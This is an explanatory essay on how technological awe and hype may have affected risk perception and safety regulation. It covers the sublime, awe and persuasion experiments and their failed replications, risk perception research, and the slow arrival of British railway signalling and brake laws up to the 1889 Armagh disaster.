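# How awe and hype shaped risk perception and regulation of past technologies, and what that suggests about AI

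## What are technological awe and hype?

Technological awe is the wonder, often mixed with fear, that people feel when they see a very large or powerful machine or structure. Hype is public talk about a technology's future that goes beyond the evidence and helps to attract money, attention or political support. Both have accompanied major inventions since at least the early nineteenth century. Crowds gathered to see the first railways, displays of electric light and early aeroplanes, and later atomic tests and Moon rockets.

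Many of the same inventions killed people, and governments often took years to require protections that engineers had already developed. Companies lobbied against safety rules, judges and legislators held firm ideas about property and contract, and sometimes nobody yet knew how to make the machine safe. Any of these could delay a law even without hype, so excitement was not necessarily the cause.

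Artificial intelligence has revived the question. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) opened a discussion among researchers by noting that the heads of many technology firms promise machines that will soon surpass human intelligence. In Hendrix's view, the investment behind that promise depends on hype and creates more of it.

### The sublime, from mountains to machines

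Before railways existed, philosophers already called awe mixed with terror "the sublime." In 1757, Edmund Burke tied it to the shock people feel before overwhelming things in nature. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), divided it into two kinds. The mathematical sublime comes from sheer size, and the dynamic sublime comes from force, such as that of a flood or a volcano, but only when the viewer is safe. In *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building*, an essay on how the historian David Nye adapted these ideas, Sousa describes how the viewer in Kant's mathematical case first feels weak and insignificant, then recovers a sense of worth because the mind can conceive of something larger than the senses can take in.

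Perry Miller, a historian of early America, applied the idea of the sublime to machines. He noticed that Americans of the early republic treated the steamboat with something close to religious reverence, as a thing of "sheer majesty and might" (quoted in *American Technological Sublime*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing). Leo Marx, another scholar of American culture, also used the idea in passing. Marx's student Nye wrote the full-length study, a book also titled *American Technological Sublime* (1994), which treats the sublime as something with a history, in which each new form partly displaces the older ones.

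Nye studied "repeated experiences of awe and wonder, often tinged with an element of terror", and was more interested in crowds of ordinary people than in solitary philosophers. In one of the book's examples, from Nevada in the early 1950s, tourists travelled to Las Vegas to watch atomic bomb tests. The local Chamber of Commerce supplied road maps to the best viewpoints, and one couple timed their wedding to an explosion. *Mushroom cloud picnics*, a review of the book in The Independent, pairs this with a marine's memory of crouching in a trench near the blast and seeing, with eyes tightly closed, the bones of a forearm.

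Distance matters in milder cases too. Sousa points to Nye's remark that railway passengers and people looking down from skyscrapers could not see the human harm behind what they were enjoying. Awe also fades. A railway or a lit street becomes ordinary within a generation, and people then need something faster or bigger to feel the same awe. Nye made an exception for the atomic bomb, which he thought familiarity could not make ordinary.

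Nye chose cases because they had awed the public, which skews the book as evidence about danger. Sousa thinks this choice explains why resistance to new machines looks so slight in it. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer, complained in Times Higher Education's *Sublime interventions* (1995) that Nye neglected the dark side, such as the tens of American railway bridges that fell down each year after the Civil War and the steamboat boilers that exploded. Bracewell also doubted that the feeling was especially American, and pointed to the Londoners who paid a shilling each in 1808 to watch Richard Trevithick's locomotive go round a circular track. The Independent worried instead that the word "sublime" stretches until almost everything seems to qualify. This looseness is a problem for anyone who wants to link awe to a law, because a newspaper's excited adjectives do not establish that its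 readers, let alone a parliamentary committee, felt awe.

### Awe, utopian rhetoric and hype

Psychologists define awe as the emotion people feel in response to something vast that does not fit their existing understanding, and they have run experiments on its effects. Awe is not a claim about the world, so it cannot be true or false, and someone can feel it without telling anybody.

Utopian rhetoric promises that a technology will cure social ills such as poverty, war or drudgery. In 1851 an American public figure praised the country's railways and telegraph lines as "metallic bands" that united all parts of the Union. According to The Independent, the railways in fact sped up industry in the North and helped turn the South into a dependent agricultural region. Ten years after the speech, North and South were at war. In an interview for BackStory's *Electric Feel*, Nye explained that such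 speeches sounded sensible at the time because Americans feared that so large a country might not hold together, and thought people who could communicate quickly and regularly would get along better. Later generations expected the same of the telephone and then of the World Wide Web.

Whether a claim is hype depends on how well the evidence supports it and what purpose it serves. Hype need not be utopian. A company that announces a better kettle for next year, with no working prototype, is hyping it. An orator at a canal opening who predicts universal brotherhood, and wants nothing from the audience, is being utopian but perhaps not hyping anything. In practice, hype and utopian claims usually occur together. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, in *Technology hypes* (2023), add that people who hype a technology tell their followers to act at once or lose the chance. They also point out that the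 word "hype" implies a rise in attention and confidence followed by a fall.

That implied fall can mislead. The consulting firm Gartner sells a well-known chart called the hype cycle, in which expectations climb to a peak, drop into a trough and then settle on a plateau of productive use. Bareis and colleagues note that the chart lacks empirical validation and that the scholar Arie Rip called it a "folk theory". Some technologies never reach the plateau. Others do roughly what their promoters said they would, but the early claims were still hype because nobody had evidence for them at the time.

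### Promises as tools

Since about 2000, a group of researchers has studied such claims in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed that scholars stop trying to predict the future and instead study how people use expectations about it in the present to raise money and coordinate their work.

An inventor with nothing to sell yet can only describe what will exist later. Investors typically put in money on the strength of that description, and officials and prospective users start to plan around it. All of them then have obligations to one another, and the inventor has to deliver. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argues that promoters will "almost necessarily" exaggerate because rival projects compete for the same money. When problems appear, they often promote their projects more insistently. Harro van Lente, whose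 work Brown draws on, found that advocates keep up the hype even as doubts grow, until the effort becomes too hard to sustain and support collapses quite suddenly.

Brown's main case is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the 1990s British researchers carried out severe experiments on primates, and regulators had to weigh the animals' suffering against the hoped-for supply of organs. Members of the body that oversaw the field later told Brown and Michael that working transplants had seemed close. One said that people often played down the harm to the animals and grossly overestimated the benefits. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight. The interviews show how a promise can affect an official's judgment, because a larger expected benefit seems to justify more risk or harm today. However, the members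 were recalling these events after the collapse, and one admitted to "being wise after the event".

Some visions of technology are held by a whole country and last much longer than a burst of hype. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for these shared pictures of a desirable society that a nation expects to reach through science and technology. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containment. In South Korea, the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its policies. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and to the anti-nuclear movement.

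The comparison is good evidence that reactor technology alone does not determine how a society reacts to it. It is weaker evidence that the imaginaries caused the different reactions, because the two countries also differed in wealth and political system. South Korea was under military-backed rule until 1987, which gave its anti-nuclear campaigners much less freedom.

### How talk could affect safety

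The way people talk about a technology might change how dangerous it seems. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging risks and benefits by how much we like something overall. If people judge technologies this way, praising a technology makes it seem safer. But Brown observed the opposite in biotechnology, where extravagant claims about its power also fed the worry that things would go horribly wrong. People can take claims that a technology will transform the world as evidence that it could also do great damage. Hype could therefore raise or lower perceived risk, and perhaps do so differently for investors and for people who live near an industrial plant.

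It might also bring in money. Investment pays for construction, and once the technology is built, its owners, workers and customers have reasons to resist expensive changes. Cause and effect are hard to separate here because money also buys publicity.

The effect on rules can come through either of these, or more directly when officials accept a promise as a reason to wait. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a related mechanism that the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so the fleet takes too many. Hype could supply similarly optimistic estimates for a new machine. Alarm could instead lead officials to adopt a rule before anyone has been hurt or before anyone knows whether the rule will help.

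### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a well-known explanation of late regulation that does not depend on hype. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology, and that this is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy but the harm is hard to foresee. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

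Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could have redesigned it without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then other technologies had been built around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, replied that most real cases lie between total ignorance and total rigidity. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further, arguing from some forty years of experience with pollution and industrial safety that new machines often do harm through familiar substances and processes, which makes the harm predictable even when the machine is novel. Industrial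 countries have brought many such risks under control, though regulation tended to arrive late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up, and advocates of control often lost the argument at first.

So some of the delay comes after the facts are known, and hype might lengthen that part. Genus and Stirling recall that Collingridge advised keeping options open, for instance by building many small units rather than a few very large, expensive ones. A rush of investment can do the opposite, locking in a design by getting it built before anyone has learned its faults.

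### Measuring the delay

Regulatory lag is the time between when people know of both a hazard and a workable remedy and when the law requires that remedy. Measuring it takes four dates. The years below are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | People outside the workshop begin to use the technology or live beside it | Year 0 |
| Known hazard | Engineers or officials establish how it injures people | Year 6 |
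| Available remedy | Someone demonstrates a protection that works at a bearable cost | Year 10 |
| Required remedy | A law or binding order makes the protection compulsory | Year 25 |

The lag here is fifteen years rather than twenty-five because it excludes the first six years, when no one understood the hazard, and the next four, when engineers were still developing the remedy. If the remedy had already existed, the lag would start when people understood the hazard.

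In real cases, the dates are harder to determine. An engineer may know of a danger long before a minister does, and a company will usually say that a remedy is not yet practical. A statute may go unenforced, or may only require what most firms already do. Moving the "available remedy" date by ten years can make a lag appear or disappear, so anyone claiming a delay has to specify whose knowledge counts and at what price a remedy becomes workable.

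Even if the lag is real, vocal enthusiasm and a late law in the same decade do not show that the enthusiasm delayed the law. Brown and Michael insist on keeping pictures of the future separate from actual events and effects, and the same caution applies to laws. The most direct evidence would be a record of decision-makers who had a remedy available and postponed it because of what they expected the technology to achieve. Private letters and committee minutes are better evidence of this than speeches, because an owner who objects to the cost of a brake may talk in public about progress instead.

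The other main source of evidence is comparison. If two places had the same hazard, the same available remedy, similar laws and equally powerful companies, a longer delay before regulation in the more excited place would suggest that hype contributed. Historians rarely find two places that match so closely. They can also check whether one country adopted rules more easily after the awe faded, but more accidents and better engineering by then could also explain the change. Another check is to compare glamorous technologies with unglamorous ones. If safety rules took as long to arrive for factory boilers as for locomotives, the locomotive's glamour explains very little of the delay. A law that passed at the height of the enthusiasm, or one that stayed blocked for years after it faded, would also be evidence against hype as the cause.

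Lobbying is the hardest rival explanation to separate from hype, because companies pay for much of the hype and then repeat it to legislators. In such cases both explanations are partly right, and it is still unclear whether the company would have won anyway with a plainer argument about cost.

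## Does awe change how people judge danger?

If wonder at a new machine delayed its safety rules, it must first have changed someone's beliefs about how dangerous the machine was or how far to trust its promoters. Psychologists have mostly studied awe and how people judge danger in separate experiments. The research on danger is older and much better established.

### What psychologists mean by awe

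The psychological definition of awe comes from Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt's *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003). In their account, every clear case involves both vastness and a "need for accommodation", meaning that the person has to revise some ideas to make sense of the new thing. Vastness can be physical, like a canyon's, or conceptual, like a grand theory's. A warehouse is vast but seldom requires rethinking, and a good card trick baffles people without seeming vast, so neither would normally count.

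Keltner and Haidt listed five other judgments that make awe more or less pleasant: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Threat matters most for the history of technology, because the sublime often included some terror, but experimenters have rarely studied it. Chirico, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *The Potential of Virtual Reality for the Investigation of Awe*, noted that laboratory studies focused on pleasant awe at large sights and rarely examined frightening awe or the need for accommodation. They also thought that the awe people felt in the laboratory tended to be weak.

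### Awe and the search for an explanation

Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported five experiments in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (2014). In some, volunteers watched either sweeping scenes from the BBC series *Planet Earth* or a news interview, then rated how strongly they believed that a god or some other non-human force plans what happens in the world. Those who had watched the awe-inspiring scenes believed it more strongly. In other experiments, volunteers looked at random strings of numbers and judged whether a human had designed them, and they were more likely to think so after feeling awe.

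Psychologists call this readiness to see events as the work of someone with a purpose "agency detection". Valdesolo and Graham traced it to uncertainty. Awe made people less tolerant of not knowing, and people who disliked not knowing were quicker to see an agent at work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, the researchers thought awe might simply push people to look for explanations of any kind, including scientific ones.

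People unsettled by a huge new machine might therefore accept the first confident account of it, which would often come from its owner. They might just as easily accept a rumour that it was deadly. Valdesolo and Graham did not test either possibility.

### Awe and weak arguments

Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010) addressed hype more directly in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* by testing how awe affects people's responses to a bad argument. Earlier researchers had found that people in a good mood tend to examine arguments less carefully, but Griskevicius and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on which positive emotion people felt.

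In their first experiment, 398 students spent up to twelve minutes writing about a memory. Some described seeing a panoramic view for the first time, which brings back a feeling of awe. Others described something funny or a time they were looking forward to a good event, and a comparison group described doing the laundry. Then, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the students read nine arguments for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students read strong arguments, such as figures on higher starting salaries, and the rest read weak ones, such as a poll a lecturer's son had taken of his friends.

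Awed students found the weak arguments less persuasive than did students who had written about laundry. Amused students found them more persuasive than the laundry group did. So did students who had been thinking about a coming pleasure, though that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mood made no clear difference to how persuasive the strong arguments were. A second experiment, which covered a different topic and used short stories to create the emotions, also found that awe made weak arguments less persuasive.

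Taken at face value, this suggests that eager anticipation of a reward does more than awe to sell a bad investment, which counts against the view that awe makes people gullible. Promoters at railway openings presumably tried to stir up both feelings, and historians cannot easily separate the two in newspaper reports of the day.

The evidence is thin, however. The first experiment divided its students into fourteen groups, averaging fewer than thirty each. If awe had no effect, a difference as large as the one between the awed and laundry groups would still turn up by chance about three times in a hundred. *Persuasion Processing*, a 2020 conference poster by Parmley, Zhang and colleagues, reported that weak arguments swayed serene people more than awed people, but serenity may have made people less critical without awe making them more so. The experiment also differs from the historical cases.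 The students remembered a view and then read about an exam, whereas someone who marvels at a locomotive and then hears claims about that same locomotive may want the claims to be true.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

In small experiments, chance differences between groups can look like real effects. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* (2026), Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues tried to reproduce three well-known findings, that awe increases agency detection, makes people kinder or more ethical, and makes them more satisfied with life. They ran three studies in 2018 and early 2019 that adapted the earlier methods. When those did not reproduce the findings, they ran three more in 2025 that closely copied particular experiments, using materials from the original researchers and 2.5 times as many participants.

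| Study | Participants | How the researchers tried to produce awe | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625, online | Video of Yosemite National Park | Awe rose; no overall effect on beliefs, helpfulness or life satisfaction |
| 2 | 570, online | Writing about an awe-inspiring experience of nature | Awe rose; no effect on the same outcomes |
| 3 | 91 students, in a laboratory | Virtual reality view rising from a building until the whole Earth was visible | Awe rose; no effect on a similar set of outcomes |
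| 4 | 300, online | The *Planet Earth* clip that Valdesolo and Graham had used | Awe rose; no overall effect on belief in God or in supernatural control |
| 5 | 188, online | Writing about an awe-inspiring natural scene | Awe rose, as did a sense of something greater than oneself; no effect on ethical choices |
| 6 | 263, online | Story about climbing the Eiffel Tower | Awe did not clearly rise; no effect on life satisfaction or the other outcomes |

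In most of the studies, the difference in awe between groups was large by the usual statistical standards. People who watched the Yosemite video rated their awe at 7.7 on an eleven-point scale, against about 4.3 for people who watched an old interview about architecture. But the Yosemite viewers tolerated uncertainty about as well as everyone else, and they gave similar judgments about whether people or computers had produced strings of numbers. Valdesolo and Graham had linked these two effects in their explanation.

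Study 4 was a partial exception. Its awed viewers believed in supernatural control more than people who watched an interview did, but not clearly more than people who watched funny animals, so any lively film might have had the same effect. Valdesolo also helped run a separate in-person replication of this experiment with nearly 300 people, which produced awe but no change in supernatural belief.

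FORRT's *Awe and humility*, a record in a database of replications, also lists a failed 2024 attempt to replicate the finding that awe makes people humbler, though the study appeared in an undergraduate journal.

None of the six studies measured how dangerous people thought a technology was. The closest measure was a set of questions in the virtual reality study about whether the world is a safe place. Awe made no detectable difference to the answers. But only 91 students took part, and one of the two comparison groups, which zoomed in from space towards the building, felt about as much awe as the main group. The only group that felt noticeably less awe was 27 students in a dull virtual living room, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Neither Valdesolo and Graham nor Griskevicius and colleagues reported any measure of perceived danger. Graziosi and colleagues did not repeat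 the test with weak arguments, so that finding does not count as a failed replication.

Frightening awe might affect judgment differently from pleasant awe. In *Influence of Positive and Threatened Awe on the Attitude Toward Norm Violations*, Sawada and Nomura (2020) showed 48 students in Kyoto either beautiful scenery or tsunamis and floods. Before and after, the students judged people who broke social rules, for instance by cycling on a motorway. Those who saw the scenery became slightly more forgiving of serious breaches, with average disapproval falling from 4.95 to 4.83 on a six-point scale, while the judgments of those who saw the disasters did not change. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the study did not measure perceived risk.

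### Chosen risks and dreaded risks

Research on how people judge danger grew out of the practical question of how much safety a society wants. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it with accident statistics, comparing the risk of death in various activities with the benefits people got from them. Starr concluded that the public accepted risks about a thousand times greater from activities people chose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial activities imposed on them.

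Starr assumed that a society reaches an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people live with are roughly the ones they accept. That assumption is generous, because people who put up with exploding boilers for thirty years may have thought the danger worthwhile, or they may have lacked information or a vote. If they lacked either, a late safety law is poor evidence that they had been content with the risk.

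In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The volunteers also rated each on nine qualities, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understood it, how new it was and whether it could kill many people at once. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of almost all these scales. The volunteers saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

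The psychologist Paul Slovic brought this research together in *Perception of risk* (1987). The table shows where four groups in Oregon and elsewhere in the United States ranked three of the thirty items, with 1 as the riskiest. The League of Women Voters and the Active Club are civic organisations.

| Item | League of Women Voters | College students | Active Club | Experts on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
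| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year, so misjudging the number of deaths does not explain their ranking. Radiation alone does not explain it either, because the same groups were not much worried by X-rays, which also expose people to radiation.

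Many of the qualities went together. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, for example, usually also seemed potentially catastrophic. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, to reduce a longer list of qualities to two main dimensions. Dread risk covered hazards that felt catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and often fatal. Unknown risk covered hazards that seemed new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Dread mattered more for policy. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

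These studies had small samples, with only fifteen people in the expert group. They also show which judgments go together, but not which comes first. People who already disliked nuclear power may have rated it worse on every scale, including dread. Still, the studies show that the number of deaths a technology causes is a poor guide to how much the public will fear it. This basic pattern does not depend on a fine statistical distinction, and it bears directly on regulation, unlike the results of the awe experiments.

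### Liking something makes it seem safer

When people think that something has large benefits, they usually think that it has small risks. In practice, one would expect risky technologies to be useful, since people have little reason to keep a machine that is both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic linked this pattern of judgment to people's general feelings. People who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

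*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2005) explains why people might rely on a general feeling like this, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. The feeling comes to mind quickly, and using it takes less effort than weighing reasons, especially when the decision is complicated.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether people judge risks and benefits by their feelings. If people use feelings to save effort, they should rely on them more when hurried. Under time pressure, people did link high benefit with low risk more strongly. In the other experiment, people read descriptions of only the benefits or only the risks of a technology such as nuclear power, which made it look better or worse. As predicted, the information shifted both judgments. For instance, people who read that the benefits were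 large tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it.

Those readers might have reasoned, reasonably enough, that an industry with large benefits could afford good engineers, or that the government would not allow something so widely used to be very dangerous. The time-pressure result is harder to explain this way, because the hurried participants had received no extra information. Carelessness alone would probably have made their answers more random and weakened the pattern.

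This is the best-supported explanation of how hype leads to complacency. It does not require a promoter to lie about safety, or even mention it. The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts, or whether it works on an inspector who has just read an accident report.

Awe could affect judgments of danger through this shortcut if it makes people feel better about whatever caused it. The Yosemite viewers in Graziosi and colleagues' first study reported more positive feelings than people in the comparison groups, but nobody asked them how dangerous the mountains were. For a machine, the effect would presumably depend on the kind of awe. A visitor who admired a locomotive from a hillside might think it safer afterwards, while one who stood beside the track as it passed might think it more dangerous. Griskevicius and colleagues cite earlier research in which fear made people see more risk,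 so awe mixed with enough fear may well increase perceived danger.

Awe and dread could also occur together without one causing the other. A nuclear reactor releases enormous power through a process few people understand, so it fits Keltner and Haidt's definition of an awe-inspiring object. The same qualities raise its scores for dread and unknown risk. If a survey found that the people most awed by reactors also feared them most, the reactors' power and strangeness might explain both feelings.

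### How news about a hazard spreads

Most people learn about a reactor or railway accident from others, and the message changes as it is passed on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for studying this. Information about a hazard passes through scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. Each emphasises some parts and leaves out others, which can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. In response, people may stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand new laws, which can affect companies and places that had nothing to do with the original event.

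The main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation of the whole industry. During the crisis, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor spread fear well beyond the area. Afterwards, operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that shutting down and restarting are the riskiest parts of running a reactor, so the precaution may have added some danger.

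Kasperson and colleagues expected a hazard to seem larger when it received heavy news coverage, when experts disagreed in public, when the reports were dramatic, and when the subject already had powerful associations, such as mushroom clouds. The amount of coverage could matter even if it was accurate. Years of excited publicity could therefore prepare people to be alarmed, by making a technology famous and giving it vivid associations before anything goes wrong. This is an inference from their framework, which they built to explain reactions to hazards, not hype.

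They also discussed the opposite case, serious dangers that interest the public little. Their examples were smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon gas in houses and a cancer-causing mould toxin in peanut butter. People can overlook a danger because it is dull or familiar rather than because they are in awe of it, so public indifference alone doesn't show that hype was the cause.

Officials respond to public concern as well. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public anxiety about contaminated food and water, the agency focused on those two sources. It knew that fumes from leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical, but politicians and the public heard little about that. This is only one case, but it shows how public fears could influence what a regulator examines before it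 writes any rule.

People's reaction to an accident also depends on what they think it reveals. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues observed that a train wreck could kill many people and cause little stir outside the victims' families, because everyone felt they understood trains. A small reactor accident could cause much more alarm if it suggested that nobody was in control. Railways were familiar by then, but in 1830 they were the unfamiliar system.

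Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling", and it is better for organising an account of events than for predicting them. They also denied that there is any "true" risk separate from how society experiences it. That makes it difficult to say how far a reaction exceeded the danger, and it means almost any reaction can be called amplified after it happens.

### A few minutes of awe and years of publicity

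Graziosi and colleagues suspected that their participants had felt too little awe for it to change anything else. They compared a short video to a "micro" dose of a drug, and suggested that religious rituals or psychedelic experiences might have larger effects. Participants who reported more awe did tend to score higher on several outcomes. This could be because strong awe has effects that weak awe lacks, or because some people, such as the religious, feel more awe to begin with.

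What people feel awe toward may matter as much as how much awe they feel. Most of the awe in these experiments came from natural scenery. Only the Eiffel Tower story was about a feat of engineering, and it did not clearly increase awe. No participant was in a crowd, had savings at stake or heard from a company that wanted something from them.

Publicity also works through repetition, which a single session cannot reproduce. Kasperson and colleagues note that people are more inclined to believe a statement after hearing it several times, especially from different sources. During a railway boom, a newspaper reader might have met the same promise every week for years, from editors, politicians and neighbours who had bought shares, and could have gone on believing it long after trains stopped inspiring awe.

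So there are good reasons to think that long publicity campaigns could do what short videos do not, but those reasons are not evidence that awe was the cause. Experiments support the claim that people see less danger in things they like, and surveys support the claim that people fear dreaded hazards out of proportion to the deaths those hazards cause. It is still conjecture that awe dulls people's sense of danger or makes them trust promoters, and the experiments with weak arguments are evidence against the claim about trust.

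Most participants in these studies were students, online volunteers or members of local clubs. Legislators deciding when to require brakes or signals had other information to consider, including engineers' reports and letters from the companies that would have to pay for the equipment.

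## Why did railway safety law take so long?

Parliament began to regulate British railways in 1840, but until 1889 it did not let a government department order existing lines to install the signals and brakes that inspectors had recommended for years. The record of debates from those years is unusually full, and ministers often explained why they were waiting.

### Wonder and fear on the first lines

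The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. Fanny Kemble, a young actress, had ridden on an engine with the line's engineer a few weeks earlier and happily compared it to flying. She wrote that her mother spent the opening day terrified. During the celebrations the politician William Huskisson fell onto the track and died of a leg injury that night, according to *The story of HMRI* (2022), a history by today's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), by the American writer Charles Francis Adams, began with Huskisson's death almost fifty years later.

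Other people feared railways without having seen an accident. Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, finds that opponents shared a sense that railways were "fundamentally unnatural" and at odds with the countryside, settled communities, and the human body and mind.

One popular story about this fear has very weak support. Gizmodo repeats a claim that Bavaria's medical board warned in about 1835 that steam travel would cause a frenzy called "delirium furiosum". The sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the story in the 1990s and found later writers repeating it but no original report. Bavaria's first line opened in December 1835, according to German History Intersections' *The Opening of the Nuremberg-Fürth Line (December 7, 1835)*.

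Doctors in the 1860s worried about railway crashes rather than speed. Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* describes passengers who walked away from collisions and developed tremors, memory loss or paralysis days or weeks later. The medical journal *The Lancet* reported that survivors dreamed of collisions. By then most travellers found trains ordinary. The historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch argued in *The Railway Journey* (1977) that this made accidents more shocking, because passengers had stopped expecting them.

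### What inspectors could and could not do

The Railway Regulation Act of August 1840 required companies to report accidents to the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, and to give a month's notice before opening a line. Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate* (2017) explains that the Board recruited its inspectors from the army's Royal Engineers. Parliament was much stricter with railway workers than with their employers. A magistrate could imprison a driver or porter for two months for being drunk at work or negligently endangering a passenger (*Railway Regulation Act 1840*, Irish Statute Book).

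From 1842 the Board could also postpone the opening of a new line on safety grounds, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015). A company that wanted to start collecting fares therefore had good reason to install whatever the inspectors asked for. Once the line had opened, the inspectors could only give advice.

The Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* put accident inquiries on a firm legal footing, though inspectors had carried them out since 1840. The same section said that no inspector "shall exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Acts in 1873 and 1878 required companies to report how much of their signalling and how many of their brakes were up to date. Parliament hoped that publicity would shame the slower companies. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP who campaigned for railway workers, complained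 in 1886 that some of these returns were untrue. In *Bill 97 second reading*, from Hansard, the official record of debates, he describes a line that claimed to use the safest signalling system while an official in Bath arranged by telegraph where its trains should pass each other.

### Block, lock and brake

Early railways kept trains apart by time. A signalman waited a few minutes after one train before letting the next follow, without knowing whether the first had broken down further along the line. Block signalling instead uses distance, dividing the line into sections. A train may enter a section only after the signalman at the next box has telegraphed that the previous train has left it. William Fothergill Cooke tried the idea on the London and Blackwall Railway in 1840 and published it in 1842, according to the London Underground Railway Society's *London Underground Signalling* (2020).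 In 1856 an inspector, Captain Tyler, reported that a five-minute gap between trains was inadequate. Hansard shows that the Board had sent companies a circular about the block system by July 1869. Some companies preferred a "permissive" version that let a second train into an occupied section with a warning. *Block Signalling*, a chapter in a Victorian manual, calls this "really no block system at all".

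Interlocking makes junctions safer by connecting the signal levers to the levers for the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signalman then cannot signal a train to proceed while the points are set the wrong way. Warburton dates the Board's first simple interlocking rules for new lines to 1860.

Brakes improved later. Guards in a few vehicles used to apply hand brakes while the driver braked the engine. A Royal Commission on railway accidents, which sat from 1874 to 1877, held trials in which express trains at 45 to 48 miles an hour needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop. Railway officials had expected them to stop in far less distance, according to a commissioner's letter in Hansard.

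A continuous brake solves this by acting on carriages all along the train. In the simplest vacuum type, the driver applies the brakes by drawing air out of a pipe, so they fail if the pipe comes apart. In an automatic brake, a vacuum or compressed air holds the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe breaks. On 30 August 1877 the Board sent companies a circular asking for brakes that were continuous, instantaneous and self-acting.

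### The Armagh disaster

On 12 June 1889, a train full of Sunday school children and other passengers left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for Warrenpoint. It had fifteen vehicles, two more than the driver had expected, and it stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long hill. The railway clerk in charge decided to take it on in two parts. The crew put stones behind some of the wheels and uncoupled the last ten vehicles. When the driver let the front part roll back slightly before starting, it bumped the rear part, which ran away down the hill.

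Another passenger train had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion and was climbing the same track. The runaway carriages hit it after rolling a mile and a half, at perhaps 40 miles an hour. Major-General Hutchinson, who investigated the crash, counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged fifteen or under, and 260 injured. In his report, transcribed in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, he also noted that staff had locked carriage doors on both sides, which probably stopped some passengers from escaping while the carriages were still moving slowly.

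Hutchinson held the clerk most responsible, for not making sure of the hand brake. In a test on the same hill, the hand brake of a similar carriage held ten vehicles without difficulty. But Hutchinson added that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The excursion train had only a simple vacuum brake, which stopped working on the rear carriages once the crew uncoupled them. Block signalling would have kept the second train in Armagh station, where Hutchinson thought the crash would have been much less violent.

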